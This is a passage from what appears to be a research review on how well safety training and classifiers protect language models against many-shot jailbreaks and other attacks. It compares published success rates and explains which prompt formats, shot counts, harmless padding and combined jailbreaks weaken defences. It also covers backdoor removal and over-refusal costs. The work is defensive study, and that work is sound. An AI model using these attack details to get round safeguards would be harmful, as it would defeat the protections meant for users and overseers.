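and the training then adjusts the weights θ to minimise

−log p_θ(y_safe | h + δ)

The two steps correspond to Fu and colleagues' suffix search and safety loss, with δ in place of the suffix. Sheshadri and colleagues applied disturbances at several layers and combined the method with a similar attack on the numbers that represent the input tokens. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the combined method reduced the success rate of the strengthened many-shot attack to 0% and that of PAIR to 3.3%.

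Wang, Qin and colleagues ran their own attacks on the model the same team had released. Past-tense and persuasion attacks each succeeded 2% of the time, down from 21% and 32% before this training. The trained model's internal states on all the attacks were clearly separate from those on ordinary requests.

The drift towards the harmless region that Chen and colleagues measured suggests why this could help against many-shot prompts. A model that has learned to refuse even when its internal state is disturbed should be able to withstand some of this drift, whatever text causes it. But the training limits the size of δ, and a long enough prompt might move the representation beyond that limit. Finding out would require a test with increasing numbers of shots.

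Wang, Qin and colleagues also tried training the model to reason about the safety of a request before answering. With the large dataset, this reduced the attack success rate on the 8B model from 50% to 17% for the past tense, from 92% to 44% for persuasion, from 58% to 0% for Self Cipher and from 96% to 68% for PAIR. Most of the successful PAIR attacks used an invented role or scenario, and adding a guideline about this at the start of the prompt reduced PAIR's success rate to 14%. The researchers wrote that guideline after seeing which attacks worked, so the 14% is not a result on an unseen attack.

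### When plain requests are enough

Under some conditions, training on plain harmful requests carries over very well. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, left the weights of five chat models unchanged and learned to turn some of their attention heads up or down. For each selected head, they multiply the output by

exp( log 5 × tanh( q · w / √d + b ) )

where q is the list of d numbers with which the head looks for relevant earlier text, rescaled to a standard size, and w and b are learned. The factor always lies between one fifth and five. The method adjusts a fifth of the heads, only while the model reads the prompt, and it learns which heads to adjust at the same time as it learns the factors.

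The training data consisted of 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. When the harmful ones were a mix of five plain requests, five handwritten jailbreaks and five prompts with adversarial suffixes, the models rejected an average of 96.58% of harmful prompts across nine attacks. When all 15 were plain requests, they rejected 96.44%. The difference is negligible, since three repetitions of the mixed training with different random seeds differed from the first result by a similar amount, averaging 96.74%.

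The results vary somewhat around the averages. The table gives the rejection rates of DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, one of the two models on which the defence worked least well.

| Harmful training examples | Plain requests | Handwritten jailbreaks | Suffixes | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.2% | 43.8% | 58.3% | 37.9% |
| 15 plain requests | 100% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| 15 handwritten jailbreaks | 100% | 98.7% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
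| 15 suffix attacks | 100% | 89.8% | 97.0% | 83.4% |
| Five of each | 100% | 72.8% | 93.2% | 81.3% |

Training on handwritten jailbreaks protected best against PAIR, which also writes in ordinary language, and training on suffixes protected best against suffixes. The defence therefore still works better when the attack resembles the training examples, although every row shows a large improvement over no defence. The mixture included five handwritten jailbreaks, yet it protected against them less well than 15 plain requests did. With so few examples, the choice of individual prompts may matter as much as their type.

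Wang, Qin and colleagues also trained models on plain requests, but theirs failed on most unseen attacks. Differences in the starting models and training methods may explain the conflicting results. Wang, Qin and colleagues had to teach refusal from scratch, while Obidov and colleagues used finished chat models that already rejected about 71% of the harmful prompts on average. Obidov and colleagues' method can only strengthen or weaken what these models already do. It also adjusts tens of thousands of parameters, compared with billions in full fine-tuning, which leaves much less room for learning a superficial cue.

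The AttentionSwitch tests also used different attacks. Six of the nine were strings of tokens found by automated search, so the average mostly reflects resistance to such strings. None of the nine used past-tense questions, persuasion or many-shot prompts. Attacks also succeeded more often when they were aimed directly at the defended models. When Obidov and colleagues ran the suffix search and PAIR against models with the defence in place, the rejection rate averaged 85.23%.

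High rejection rates can also be misleading. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 mixed examples reached a rejection rate of 96.14%, but the models then gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of harmless requests. A test of transfer therefore needs to include harmless requests too.

### What many-shot training does to other attacks

Chen and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues measured how other kinds of training affect many-shot attacks. No one seems to have published the reverse test, in which a model is trained on many-shot attacks alone and then tested against PAIR, Crescendo or past-tense questions. Ackerman and Panickssery tried no other type of jailbreak on their model. They did test it on 200 plainly harmful requests from OR-Bench, a public test of refusals, and it refused slightly more often than before training, though not significantly. These requests contained no jailbreak, so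 the result only shows that the training did not damage ordinary refusals.

The defence is most likely to weaken attacks that take several turns. The examples with genuine role tags train the model to behave properly after an assistant has misbehaved many times, and it would need a similar ability after Crescendo had led it to give a few bad replies. But Crescendo's early replies are often innocuous, while the shots in the training data are openly harmful, so the model might not detect a gradual shift towards harmful replies. PAIR and past-tense questions need no earlier exchanges, so any protection against them would have to come from a general increase in caution or from the extra practice in refusing.

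Training two copies of a model could separate these effects. One would train on many-shot prompts with safe endings, and the other on the same final questions and safe answers without the shots. If both became equally resistant to PAIR, the shots would have contributed nothing to that resistance. The second copy would also show how much of the improvement against many-shot attacks comes from refusals alone. Sheshadri and colleagues' result suggests that refusals could account for a substantial part of the improvement on harmful questions. This is less likely for the insult attacks, where the final question is harmless and the model already answered it politely without the shots.

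Tests of whether the defence carries over should also look for attacks that become more effective, which a developer who measured only many-shot attacks would miss. Jailbreak Chat worked better on both of Wang, Qin and colleagues' models after training on the larger dataset, and PAIR may have worked better on Sheshadri and colleagues' model after refusal training.

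## Can training examples cover the space of possible attacks?

A developer can train only on the attacks in a dataset, while an attacker can send any prompt that fits in the context window. Whether this imbalance matters depends on what the model learns from the examples. If it learns to refuse a harmful request whatever comes before it, a few thousand examples could be enough. If it learns to recognise particular layouts and topics, an attacker only has to find a layout or topic that the dataset lacks.

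### How many-shot attacks vary

Many-shot attacks differ in the number of shots, the format of the invented conversation, the topic of the shots and the content of the invented answers. An attacker can also combine the shots with another jailbreak. Someone who wants the ending of a novel could use 50 exchanges or 500, lay them out as a chat or an interview, and include questions about films.

Training on a few prompt formats might protect against others. When Anil and colleagues swapped, translated or replaced the role tags, the intercept of the curve changed but the exponent stayed about the same, so the formats probably work through the same mechanism. But the team compared only three alternatives with the standard format, all on the insult attacks.

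Attackers often have no examples of what they want, such as instructions for a weapon, so they may have to fill the prompt with shots about something else. Anil and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 2.0 for deceptive content after shots on other topics. Shots about discrimination alone did not work, but shots from every category except deception worked about as well as shots about deception. Most of the other categories they tested showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a long and diverse enough prompt could work for almost any request. If so, a training set needs attacks whose shots cover many topics and don't match the final question.

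*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found no consistent advantage for diverse shots over shots on a single topic, such as cybersecurity or privacy. One possible reason its result differs from Anil and colleagues' is that it used examples from public datasets, whereas they had a model write new ones. The two teams also attacked different models and used different prompts.

Combining attacks can reduce the number of shots an attacker needs, as Anil and colleagues found when they added a second jailbreak written in ordinary language to each shot. An adversarial suffix made harmful answers much more likely when there were no shots, but had far less effect in longer prompts. Anil and colleagues suspect that the suffix worked only at a certain position in the text, and that each added shot moved it. They did not try optimising a suffix for a finished many-shot prompt, which might have worked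 better. Some combinations are therefore weak, but a developer can't easily tell which without testing them.

### Harmless and repeated examples

The invented answers don't have to be harmful for the attack to work. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* compared prompts of up to 128,000 tokens filled with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges or an equal mixture. Each prompt ended with one of 50 requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o had refused without examples. On the Llama models, harmless exchanges led to harmful answers more often than harmful exchanges did, at every length tested. Filling the prompt with one repeated exchange also worked better than using hundreds of different harmful ones, especially if the repeated exchange was harmless.

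The prompts in these comparisons combined the shots with a malicious opening instruction, and the models mostly resisted the shots when a safe instruction replaced it. The malicious instruction was the same for harmful and harmless shots, so it can't explain why their effects differed, but harmless shots might have little effect without it.

The finding is still a problem for a dataset in which every attack contains harmful answers. A model trained on such data could learn to be cautious only after it sees an assistant misbehave, and so not be cautious when the history is harmless. The rest of the training mix could make this worse. In Ackerman and Panickssery's recipe, long harmless conversations always continue with an ordinary helpful answer, so the model might learn to comply whenever the history is harmless.

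A developer can fill this particular gap by adding long harmless conversation histories followed by a harmful request and a refusal. Anil and colleagues included this combination in their supervised training, but with at most 10 shots. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* argues that training on harmful examples may not be an effective defence, since the models seem to pick up a general tendency to answer regardless of content. Its experiments did not include a model trained on many-shot attacks, so this remains a prediction.

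### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer wants at least one training example for every type of attack and divides the attacks as follows. The numbers are made up and rather low.

| What varies | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shots | From a handful to several hundred | 5 |
| Format | Genuine tags, invented tags, play script, table | 4 |
| Topic of the shots | One of ten subjects | 10 |
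| Content of the answers | Harmful, harmless, repeated, meaningless | 4 |
| Second jailbreak | None, or one of four | 5 |

This gives 5 × 4 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 types, more than the roughly 2,400 attacks in Ackerman and Panickssery's training set. If the shots can mix topics, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible sets of topics instead of ten, and the total rises to 409,200. Adding a choice of 20 languages would raise it to more than eight million.

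Training examples can still cover a very large number of attacks if the attacks share something a model can learn. Children learn to add without seeing every pair of numbers, because all the sums follow one rule. An attacker who draws 50 shots from a list of 500, in any order, can produce more than 10¹³³ different prompts, far more than any dataset could hold. Yet Ackerman and Panickssery's model resisted new selections of shots after seeing only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, because it had learned something that the selections had in common.

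Coverage therefore depends on which common feature the model learns. "The assistant has misbehaved many times" fits every attack in a dataset of harmful examples, but not attacks with harmless shots. "The final request is harmful" fits both, but not the insult attacks, where the final question is innocent and only the answer is bad. It also requires the model to recognise disguised requests, and models trained on refusals often failed to do so when a request was in the past tense. A broader rule would be to answer the final message as if the invented exchanges weren't there, but that would prevent the model from learning from useful examples in the prompt.

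Several of these rules fit the same training data, so the data doesn't determine which one the model learns. Developers can only find out by testing the model on attacks for which the rules would produce different responses.

### The Purple Problem

One reason training might fail to cover the attacks is that harm is hard to define. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removes this difficulty by using an unambiguous definition, in which an answer is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". If a defence fails on this task, the cause must therefore be enforcement, meaning the method that is supposed to keep the model within the definition.

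Researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite a forbidden word, on 17 topics such as science, history and sport, and set aside 285 of them for testing. They then fine-tuned three open models with 7 billion parameters to prefer answers without the word. The fine-tuned models never used the word when answering ordinary questions. But when the researchers added an adversarial suffix, which they had found using only ten of the training questions, the models almost always produced the word again.

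For adversarial training, they collected ten such suffixes, added one at random to half of the training questions and continued the fine-tuning. They tested the resulting models on ten new suffixes, which they had found by attacking the versions from before this training. Finally, they ran the search again on the adversarially trained models. The table gives the percentage of answers that avoided the word.

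| Model | Original model, plain questions | Fine-tuned, plain questions | Fine-tuned, suffixes | Adversarially trained, new suffixes | Adversarially trained, repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 11.6% | 100% | 1.1% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 10.9% | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 15.1% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 7.7% |

The new suffixes differed from those in training, but they came from the same search against the same earlier model. The adversarially trained models had learned to resist what that search produced, but a search against the trained models themselves found suffixes of another kind. A developer who had tested only on suffixes from the first search would have considered the problem solved.

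After adversarial training, the search on Llama-IT needed a 300-token suffix and 2,300 steps, up from 100 tokens and 500 steps. The attacker had to do more work but still succeeded, which resembles the higher intercept that Anil and colleagues found for many-shot attacks. Llama-2-chat resisted the repeated search when the attack used the model's chat template, but not when Kim and colleagues left the template out.

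The result is weaker evidence about adversarial training in the strict sense, which repeats the search for attacks during training. Kim and colleagues trained on ten fixed suffixes, so their test mainly shows the weakness of a fixed collection. Datasets of many-shot attacks are usually fixed too. The attacker also had full access to the weights, unlike users of a hosted model, and needed to extract only a single word.

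On the other hand, the defender's task was much easier than a real one. If this kind of training can't reliably stop a model from using one word, it probably won't enforce a rule against "harmful" answers, where even people disagree about the borderline cases.

Filtering the model's output avoids the enforcement problem that training leaves, because a program that deletes every answer containing "purple" can't fail. But a filter for real harm is only as good as its definition of harm. Kim and colleagues used the classifier that comes with HarmBench to filter answers to a reading comprehension test. It rejected 64.3% of Llama-2-chat's answers, although the test consists of ordinary questions about short texts.

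Automated attackers are also getting better at adapting to their targets. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) let an attacking model update its own weights during each attack, which raised its average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4% with the same limit of 120 attempts.

### Searching the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal state to try to avoid having to list prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this to generalise better because a model's internal representations are more abstract than the text it reads. Many differently worded prompts might have similar internal effects, so one disturbance could represent them all. This could explain why the method also stopped the many-shot attacks in their tests.

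Sheshadri and colleagues tested this idea more directly with backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that make a model behave harmfully. They took five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors and tried to remove the backdoors without using the trigger phrases. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. With one of the triggers in the prompt, the original model scored −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised this to only −8.7, and adding the internal disturbances raised it to 2.7. Training with the disturbances had protected the model against an input that was not in the dataset, as a defence against unforeseen attacks must.

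Testing by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama model still answered some harmful questions presented as an interest in school history. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on which layers they disturbed and by how much.

The search for disturbances can also be too narrow. It usually aims at one prepared harmful answer, so the disturbances may all push the model towards the same direct compliance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, search for many different disturbances at once and do not give the search a target answer. They add each of K vectors to an early layer and measure the average change, c_k, that it causes in a deeper layer over a batch of harmful requests. They put these changes side by side as the columns of a matrix C and look for the vectors that maximise its nuclear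 norm, written ‖C‖\*, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This norm obeys

‖C‖\* ≤ ‖c₁‖ + ‖c₂‖ + … + ‖c_K‖

and the two sides are equal only if all the changes are at right angles to each other. Two changes of length 1 that point in the same direction give a norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. The search therefore favours disturbances that have strong effects and differ from one another. In the experiments, some of the resulting vectors made the model comply directly, while others made it play a role, write code or switch language. The model then learned to refuse under all of them.

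The clearest improvement was against CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in a programming task. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack's average harmfulness score fell from 23.3 to 19.9 with the older kind of latent training, and to 6.3 with the new method. The gain was smaller against requests in other languages, where the older method was already fairly successful.

In a further test on the same model, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared training on all 512 vectors with training on the 64 that differed most. The two versions were about equally robust, and both did better than a version trained with one disturbance at a time. This is good evidence that the variety of the attacks matters more than their number, at least for disturbances of this kind. But none of the tests used many-shot jailbreaks. The method also adds vectors to the model's existing state, so it covers only a limited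 region around that state, and a prompt with hundreds of shots might move the state further.

### Generating more varied prompts

Another way to improve coverage is to generate a wider range of prompts automatically. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fail in two ways. The search for attacks may miss the worst-case change to a given prompt, or the dataset may lack whole groups of natural prompts, such as questions in the past tense. Most research has focused on the search, but they set out to improve the dataset.

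Researchers used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can take the beginning of a harmful answer and write prompts that might have led to it. For each harmful behaviour in their training set, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect. They then trained that model on the resulting 1,600 prompts, searching for perturbations of each one.

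One experiment tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five attacks on 100 harmful behaviours. After latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations, at least one attack succeeded for 94% of the behaviours. Adding the generated prompts to this training lowered the figure to 36%. Training on the generated prompts alone left it at 88%, because the model was still vulnerable to an attack that makes many random changes to a prompt's wording.

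The fall from 94% to 36% overstates the benefit for unfamiliar attacks. The attack responsible for nearly all of the 94% also fills in prompts with a diffusion model, so it closely resembles the new training data. None of the four other attacks succeeded more than 15% of the time against either version. The experiment still shows that a model can look robust on several standard attacks and fail almost completely on one that its training data did not cover.

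The quality of the prompts made a large difference. The protected model resisted the diffusion attack 78% of the time after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, but only 39% of the time after training on the 16 least effective. With even a single effective prompt per behaviour, resistance was 46%. If the same is true of many-shot attacks, a developer should select shots that jailbreak the model rather than just add more at random.

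Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also prove a bound on what a generated dataset can miss:

|R_real − R_generated| ≤ 2Mε

R_real is the model's average loss under attack on real prompts, and R_generated is the same average on generated ones. M is the maximum magnitude of the loss, and ε measures how much the generated prompts differ in distribution from the real ones. A more realistic generator gives a more reliable estimate of the risk, but nobody knows the distribution of real prompts, so a developer can't calculate ε. The bound also concerns average loss. A type of prompt that makes up one in a million real prompts barely affects that average, but an attacker who finds that type can use it every time.

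### Retraining after an attack appears

A developer who can't foresee every attack could react quickly to new ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot attacks. They assumed that the developer notices an attack only after it has succeeded. A language model then uses the example to write similar attacks for other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each kind of jailbreak. Their most effective method used these attacks to retrain an input classifier, a separate model that screens prompts before they reach the chat model, and left the chat model unchanged.

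After the developer had seen one example of each kind of attack, the average success rate fell by 99.6% for further attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions. The altered many-shot attack used prompts with more shots. When the researchers trained only on the observed attacks, the average success rate over both groups was about 12%, and adding the full number of generated examples lowered it to 1.3%.

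These averages cover six kinds of attack and three chat models, so the result for many-shot attacks alone could be better or worse. The classifier could also process only 8,192 tokens and dropped the middle of longer inputs. If the many-shot prompts exceeded this limit, adding more shots would hardly have changed the classifier's input, so the altered version would have been an easy test.

The original classifier blocked every plain many-shot prompt because the harmful text was visible. To get past it, Peng and colleagues had to add text aimed at the classifier to every shot. Their retrained classifier might also be vulnerable to an attack designed against it, but they did not test one. With this approach, the first attacks will also succeed. That may be tolerable for insults or for crimes that require extended help from the model, but not if a single answer could cause a disaster.

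### Classifiers around the model

Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that adversarial training is not enough on its own. Developers can add classifiers that check the conversation independently of the chat model, so an attacker has to defeat both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Both classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes to match a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

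The classifier for answers reads the model's output as it appears and can stop it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, this helps against many-shot jailbreaking because the shots influence the chat model but are not part of the text that the classifier reads. The classifier is therefore unaffected by whether an attacker used 50 shots or 500, or wrote them as a chat or a play. The developer only has to cover the forms that a harmful answer could take, rather than every prompt that could lead to one.

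Those forms vary too, because an attacker can ask for the answer in code words or in harmless-looking pieces, and a classifier that sees only the output may not recognise it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore uses a classifier that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, but this also exposes the classifier to anything the attacker has written in the prompt to mislead it. The paper's proposals for further work include using automated attacks to improve the classifiers' training data and training the chat model itself to resist requests for disguised answers.

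## Do released models resist many-shot attacks?

Meta has said that it trains released models against many-shot attacks. In 2024 it fine-tuned its Llama 3 models on prompts containing examples of unsafe behaviour, each paired with a safe answer. Meta reported that this effectively neutralised longer attacks, even with 256 shots, and had little or no effect on over-refusal or on most measures of helpfulness. If so, the defence works at more than five times the length that Ackerman and Panickssery tested. But outside researchers who attacked the smallest Llama 3.1 model got harmful answers to anywhere from none to three-quarters of their requests.

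### Meta's own test

Meta built an artificial chat history from unsafe requests and answers, added a final request unrelated to the earlier ones, and measured how often the model's answer broke its safety policies. It published results for its largest model, Llama 3 405B, and for unnamed competitors. The 405B model broke the policies less often than either of the two competitors Meta discusses. It did better than one of them both with and without Llama Guard, a separate Meta classifier that screens prompts and answers.

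Meta did not measure over-refusal in the many-shot test, because it had no harmless prompts to match the attacks. A model that refused every request after a long run of harmful exchanges would have got a perfect score, but it would also refuse a content moderator who pastes in a hundred abusive conversations and asks for a summary. In a related test with questions about long documents, the 405B model refused harmless questions less often than one competitor and more often than the other.

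Nobody outside Meta can repeat the test because the prompts are internal. Meta also compared its model with other companies' models, not with a version of Llama trained without the many-shot examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from those examples. The final request was unrelated to the shots, which may have made the attack easier to resist. Anil and colleagues found that shots on a single topic unrelated to the request sometimes failed, although shots on a mixture of topics worked well.

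### Conflicting results on Llama 3.1

Three outside tests included both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from another developer. Chen and colleagues used up to 256 shots. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) introduces an attack that hides a harmful request in a long harmless text, and uses many-shot jailbreaking for comparison. The figures from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* are for prompts that open with an ordinary, harmless instruction.

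| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, highest rate on HarmBench | 63.5% | 39.5% |
| *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, 256 shots | 0% | 10.0% |
| *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, 512 shots | 0% | 92.0% |

Prompt format could explain much of the disagreement about Llama. In the test with no successes, the researchers wrote "User:" and "Assistant:" as plain text. Ackerman and Panickssery got a similar result before doing their own training. Their 48-shot attacks with invented tags almost never worked on harmful questions, but attacks with genuine tags often did. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who adds harmful content over several turns of a conversation, which suggests that they used genuine tags.

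This doesn't explain why Meta's result was so much better, because its test also used a chat history. Model size might explain it. Meta found that its 8B models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B models to become comparably safe, so a recipe that protects the 405B model could leave the 8B model exposed. But larger models tend to learn faster from the shots, and in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* the 70B version of Llama 3.1 did worse than the 8B.

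The results also depend on which requests are tested. Several models had refused the 50 requests behind the zeros when asked directly, but other test sets contain requests that a model will sometimes answer with little persuasion. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, the hidden-request attack succeeded on Llama 23.7% of the time with the shortest context and 58.8% with the largest amount of harmless text around the request, which made harmless padding more effective than the many-shot attack.

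Chen and colleagues also made their shots unusually uniform. Every question began with "How can I" and every answer was a bulleted list of instructions, which gives the model a very clear pattern to continue. They used Llama Guard 3 to check that the shots were harmful and to judge the model's answers. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* drew its shots from a range of public datasets and used GPT-4o as the judge, which agreed with the correct label in 96% of cases. The judges may explain some of the gap between 0% and 63.5%, but it is too large to attribute to errors by a judge with that accuracy.

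A separate filter probably doesn't explain the models' resistance. Researchers can run the Llama models on their own computers without one, and Meta reported results for its model both with and without its Llama Guard filter.

### Where the resistance breaks down

On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, attacks with an ordinary opening instruction succeeded 4% of the time at 256 shots, the length at which Meta reported that its defence worked, and 78% of the time at 512. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same jump, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that Meta's training stopped working just beyond the lengths it covered. The total length of the prompt also seems to matter more than the number of shots. With a malicious opening instruction, attacks on the 70B model succeeded between 80% and 88% of the time when the prompt filled the 128,000-token window, whether it held 128 long shots, 512 medium ones or 2,048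 short ones.

The 256-shot result also depends on the length of the shots. With the malicious instruction, the success rate on the 70B model at 256 shots was again 4% for medium-length shots, but 53.5% for much shorter ones. A developer's report that a model resists 256 shots is therefore little evidence that it resists 256 shots of another kind.

The 8B model did not break down at 512 shots, but the attack still seems to have affected it. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports that the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as shots were added, while the success rate stayed near zero. One would expect this if training had raised the intercept without flattening the curve. This evidence is only suggestive, because NLL also tends to fall in long prompts for other reasons.

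Some of the results look like the effect of training on unsafe demonstrations. When the prompt opened with a strong jailbreak instruction, adding harmful examples made the 8B model safer. Attacks succeeded 93% of the time with 2 examples, 44% with 8 and never with 16 or more. Success rates on Qwen2.5-7B also fell at first, though more slowly, so Meta's training can't be the whole explanation.

With the same malicious instruction, the attack succeeded on the 70B model 44.5% of the time after 32 harmless shots, compared with 2% after 32 harmful ones. Before instruction tuning, the 8B model was more vulnerable to harmful shots than the finished version and less vulnerable to harmless ones.

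This is some evidence that a model trained on harmful histories learns to be careful only when the history is harmful. The evidence is indirect because the two versions differ in all of Meta's instruction and safety training, not just in the many-shot examples.

### Hosted models

The commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested were much harder to attack than the small open ones. With HarmBench requests and what they describe as 32 shots, the attack succeeded 10.2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test of longer prompts, the success rate at 256 shots was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Although these rates were low, both models became more vulnerable as the number of shots increased.

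The 32-shot label on the main results may not be accurate, because the test of longer prompts gives the same rates for Llama and Qwen at higher shot counts. If the main results give each model's highest rate, the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could also come from longer attacks. This seems unlikely for GPT-4o, because the average prompt was 2,649 tokens long, including a short safety example that the researchers added. That is enough for about 32 brief exchanges but not for hundreds. The average prompt also fills only 2% of GPT-4o's 128,000-token window, so an attacker could send a much longer one.

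Other tests found Gemini models less resistant. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, the many-shot attack succeeded 50.0% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose safety filter the researchers could switch off. The success rate was 13.9% without shots, 46.4% with 4 shots and 20.6% with 256. Filling the prompt with copies of one harmless exchange, which worked well on Llama, reduced the rate to 3.0%. The tests used different prompts, so they can't establish whether Google made later models safer.

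GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also resisted many-shot attacks much better than attacks spread over a conversation. On HarmBench, Crescendo succeeded 46.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 57.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while X-Teaming succeeded 89.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 36.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either training aimed at many-shot prompts or an input filter could produce this pattern. A filter could do so because a many-shot prompt contains pages of openly harmful text, while Crescendo begins with innocent questions. In Peng and colleagues' tests, such a filter blocked every plain many-shot prompt.

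### What a low success rate means

An attack's reported success rate also depends on how the researchers judged the answers and how many attempts they made. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open models, using the same 50 requests each time. One attack put 20 harmful question-and-answer pairs before the request. The table gives the success rates with and without these pairs.

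| Judge | Vicuna-7B, plain | Vicuna-7B, 20 shots | Qwen3-8B, plain | Qwen3-8B, 20 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 30% | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 24% | 44% | 0% | 2% |

On Vicuna, the effect of the shots ranged from none to nearly doubling the success rate, depending on the judge. Qwen3-8B resisted the attack whichever judge the researchers used, but 20 shots is a short attack. The Llama 2 model in the same study never gave a harmful answer to the 20-shot prompt. The context for Llama 2 and Vicuna was limited to 2,048 tokens, or about 100 per shot, so those tests are weak evidence about long prompts.

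Most of these tests count one answer per request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times succeeds at least once about 88% of the time. This overstates the risk if a model always answers the same tenth of requests and always refuses the rest, and published averages don't show how close models come to doing this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found that repetition can matter a great deal, even without a jailbreak. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when asked once, but when they collected 100 answers to each request, the Qwen3 judge counted half of the requests as successful attacks.

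### Why training can't take all the credit

OpenAI now tests for this kind of persistence. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attackers that converse with the model and adjust their strategy. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a given number of attempts. OpenAI also tests the model on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them written by an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, and attributes this to its robustness training.

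Both tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so they are better evidence about training than an attack on ChatGPT would be. But in the section on jailbreaks, OpenAI gives no separate result for many-shot attacks and does not say whether the training data includes them. OpenAI also describes Astra as more robust "across longer trajectories", but testing a model over a long series of real turns is different from testing it on a prompt filled with invented ones.

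Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 that detect jailbreak attempts and stop the model from responding. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, these two later releases are the same model, but only Fable has the classifiers. If a many-shot attack failed on Fable 5.1 and worked on Mythos 5.1, the difference would be due to the classifiers, since the training is identical.

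Safety instructions in a system prompt can also change the result. Anthropic's safety tests found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. An outsider who tested only the website would have attributed some of the instructions' effect to the model itself.

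*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* left out most commercial models because the researchers could not switch off the built-in filters. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as users would encounter them, without access to their inner workings. Their rates of about 10% are useful for deciding whether to rely on those products. To find out what many-shot training contributed, a developer would have to attack two versions of the same model, one trained with the many-shot examples and one without, with every other safeguard turned off.

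## What does the training cost, and do cheaper defences work as well?

A model trained to ignore harmful examples in a prompt might also ignore useful ones. For example, a librarian might paste forty catalogue entries into a prompt and ask for the next one in the same style. That prompt is laid out much like a many-shot jailbreak, so a model that has learned to disregard long runs of examples might write the entry in its own way. The training could also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that looks harmful.

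### Checks on the trained Llama model

Ackerman and Panickssery tested in-context learning by showing the model between 1 and 64 rows of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching row of the words "evens" and "odds". They gave no instructions, so the model had to work out the task from the examples. The trained model did essentially as well as the original. This is reassuring but narrow, because the training data included number sequences to preserve this ability. A harder test would use examples of something the model wouldn't write by default, such as lines for a rude character in a play.

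The over-refusal test used 200 harmless requests from OR-Bench that look harmful. The trained model refused significantly fewer of them than the original. This may be because the insult attacks in the training data end with a polite answer to a harmless question rather than a refusal. If the attacks covered every length in their ranges, about 1,400 of the 2,400 attack examples ended this way, so most of them taught the model to help.

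On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives answers to open-ended questions and follow-ups a score out of ten, the average fell from 7.85 to 7.73. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.33 to a loss of 0.57, so a moderate loss is still possible.

The clearest drawback of the training appeared in long, harmless conversations. Two judge models compared the two versions' replies side by side, in both orders, and chose the more appropriate reply. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each version won.

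| Earlier conversation | Judge | Trained model preferred | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
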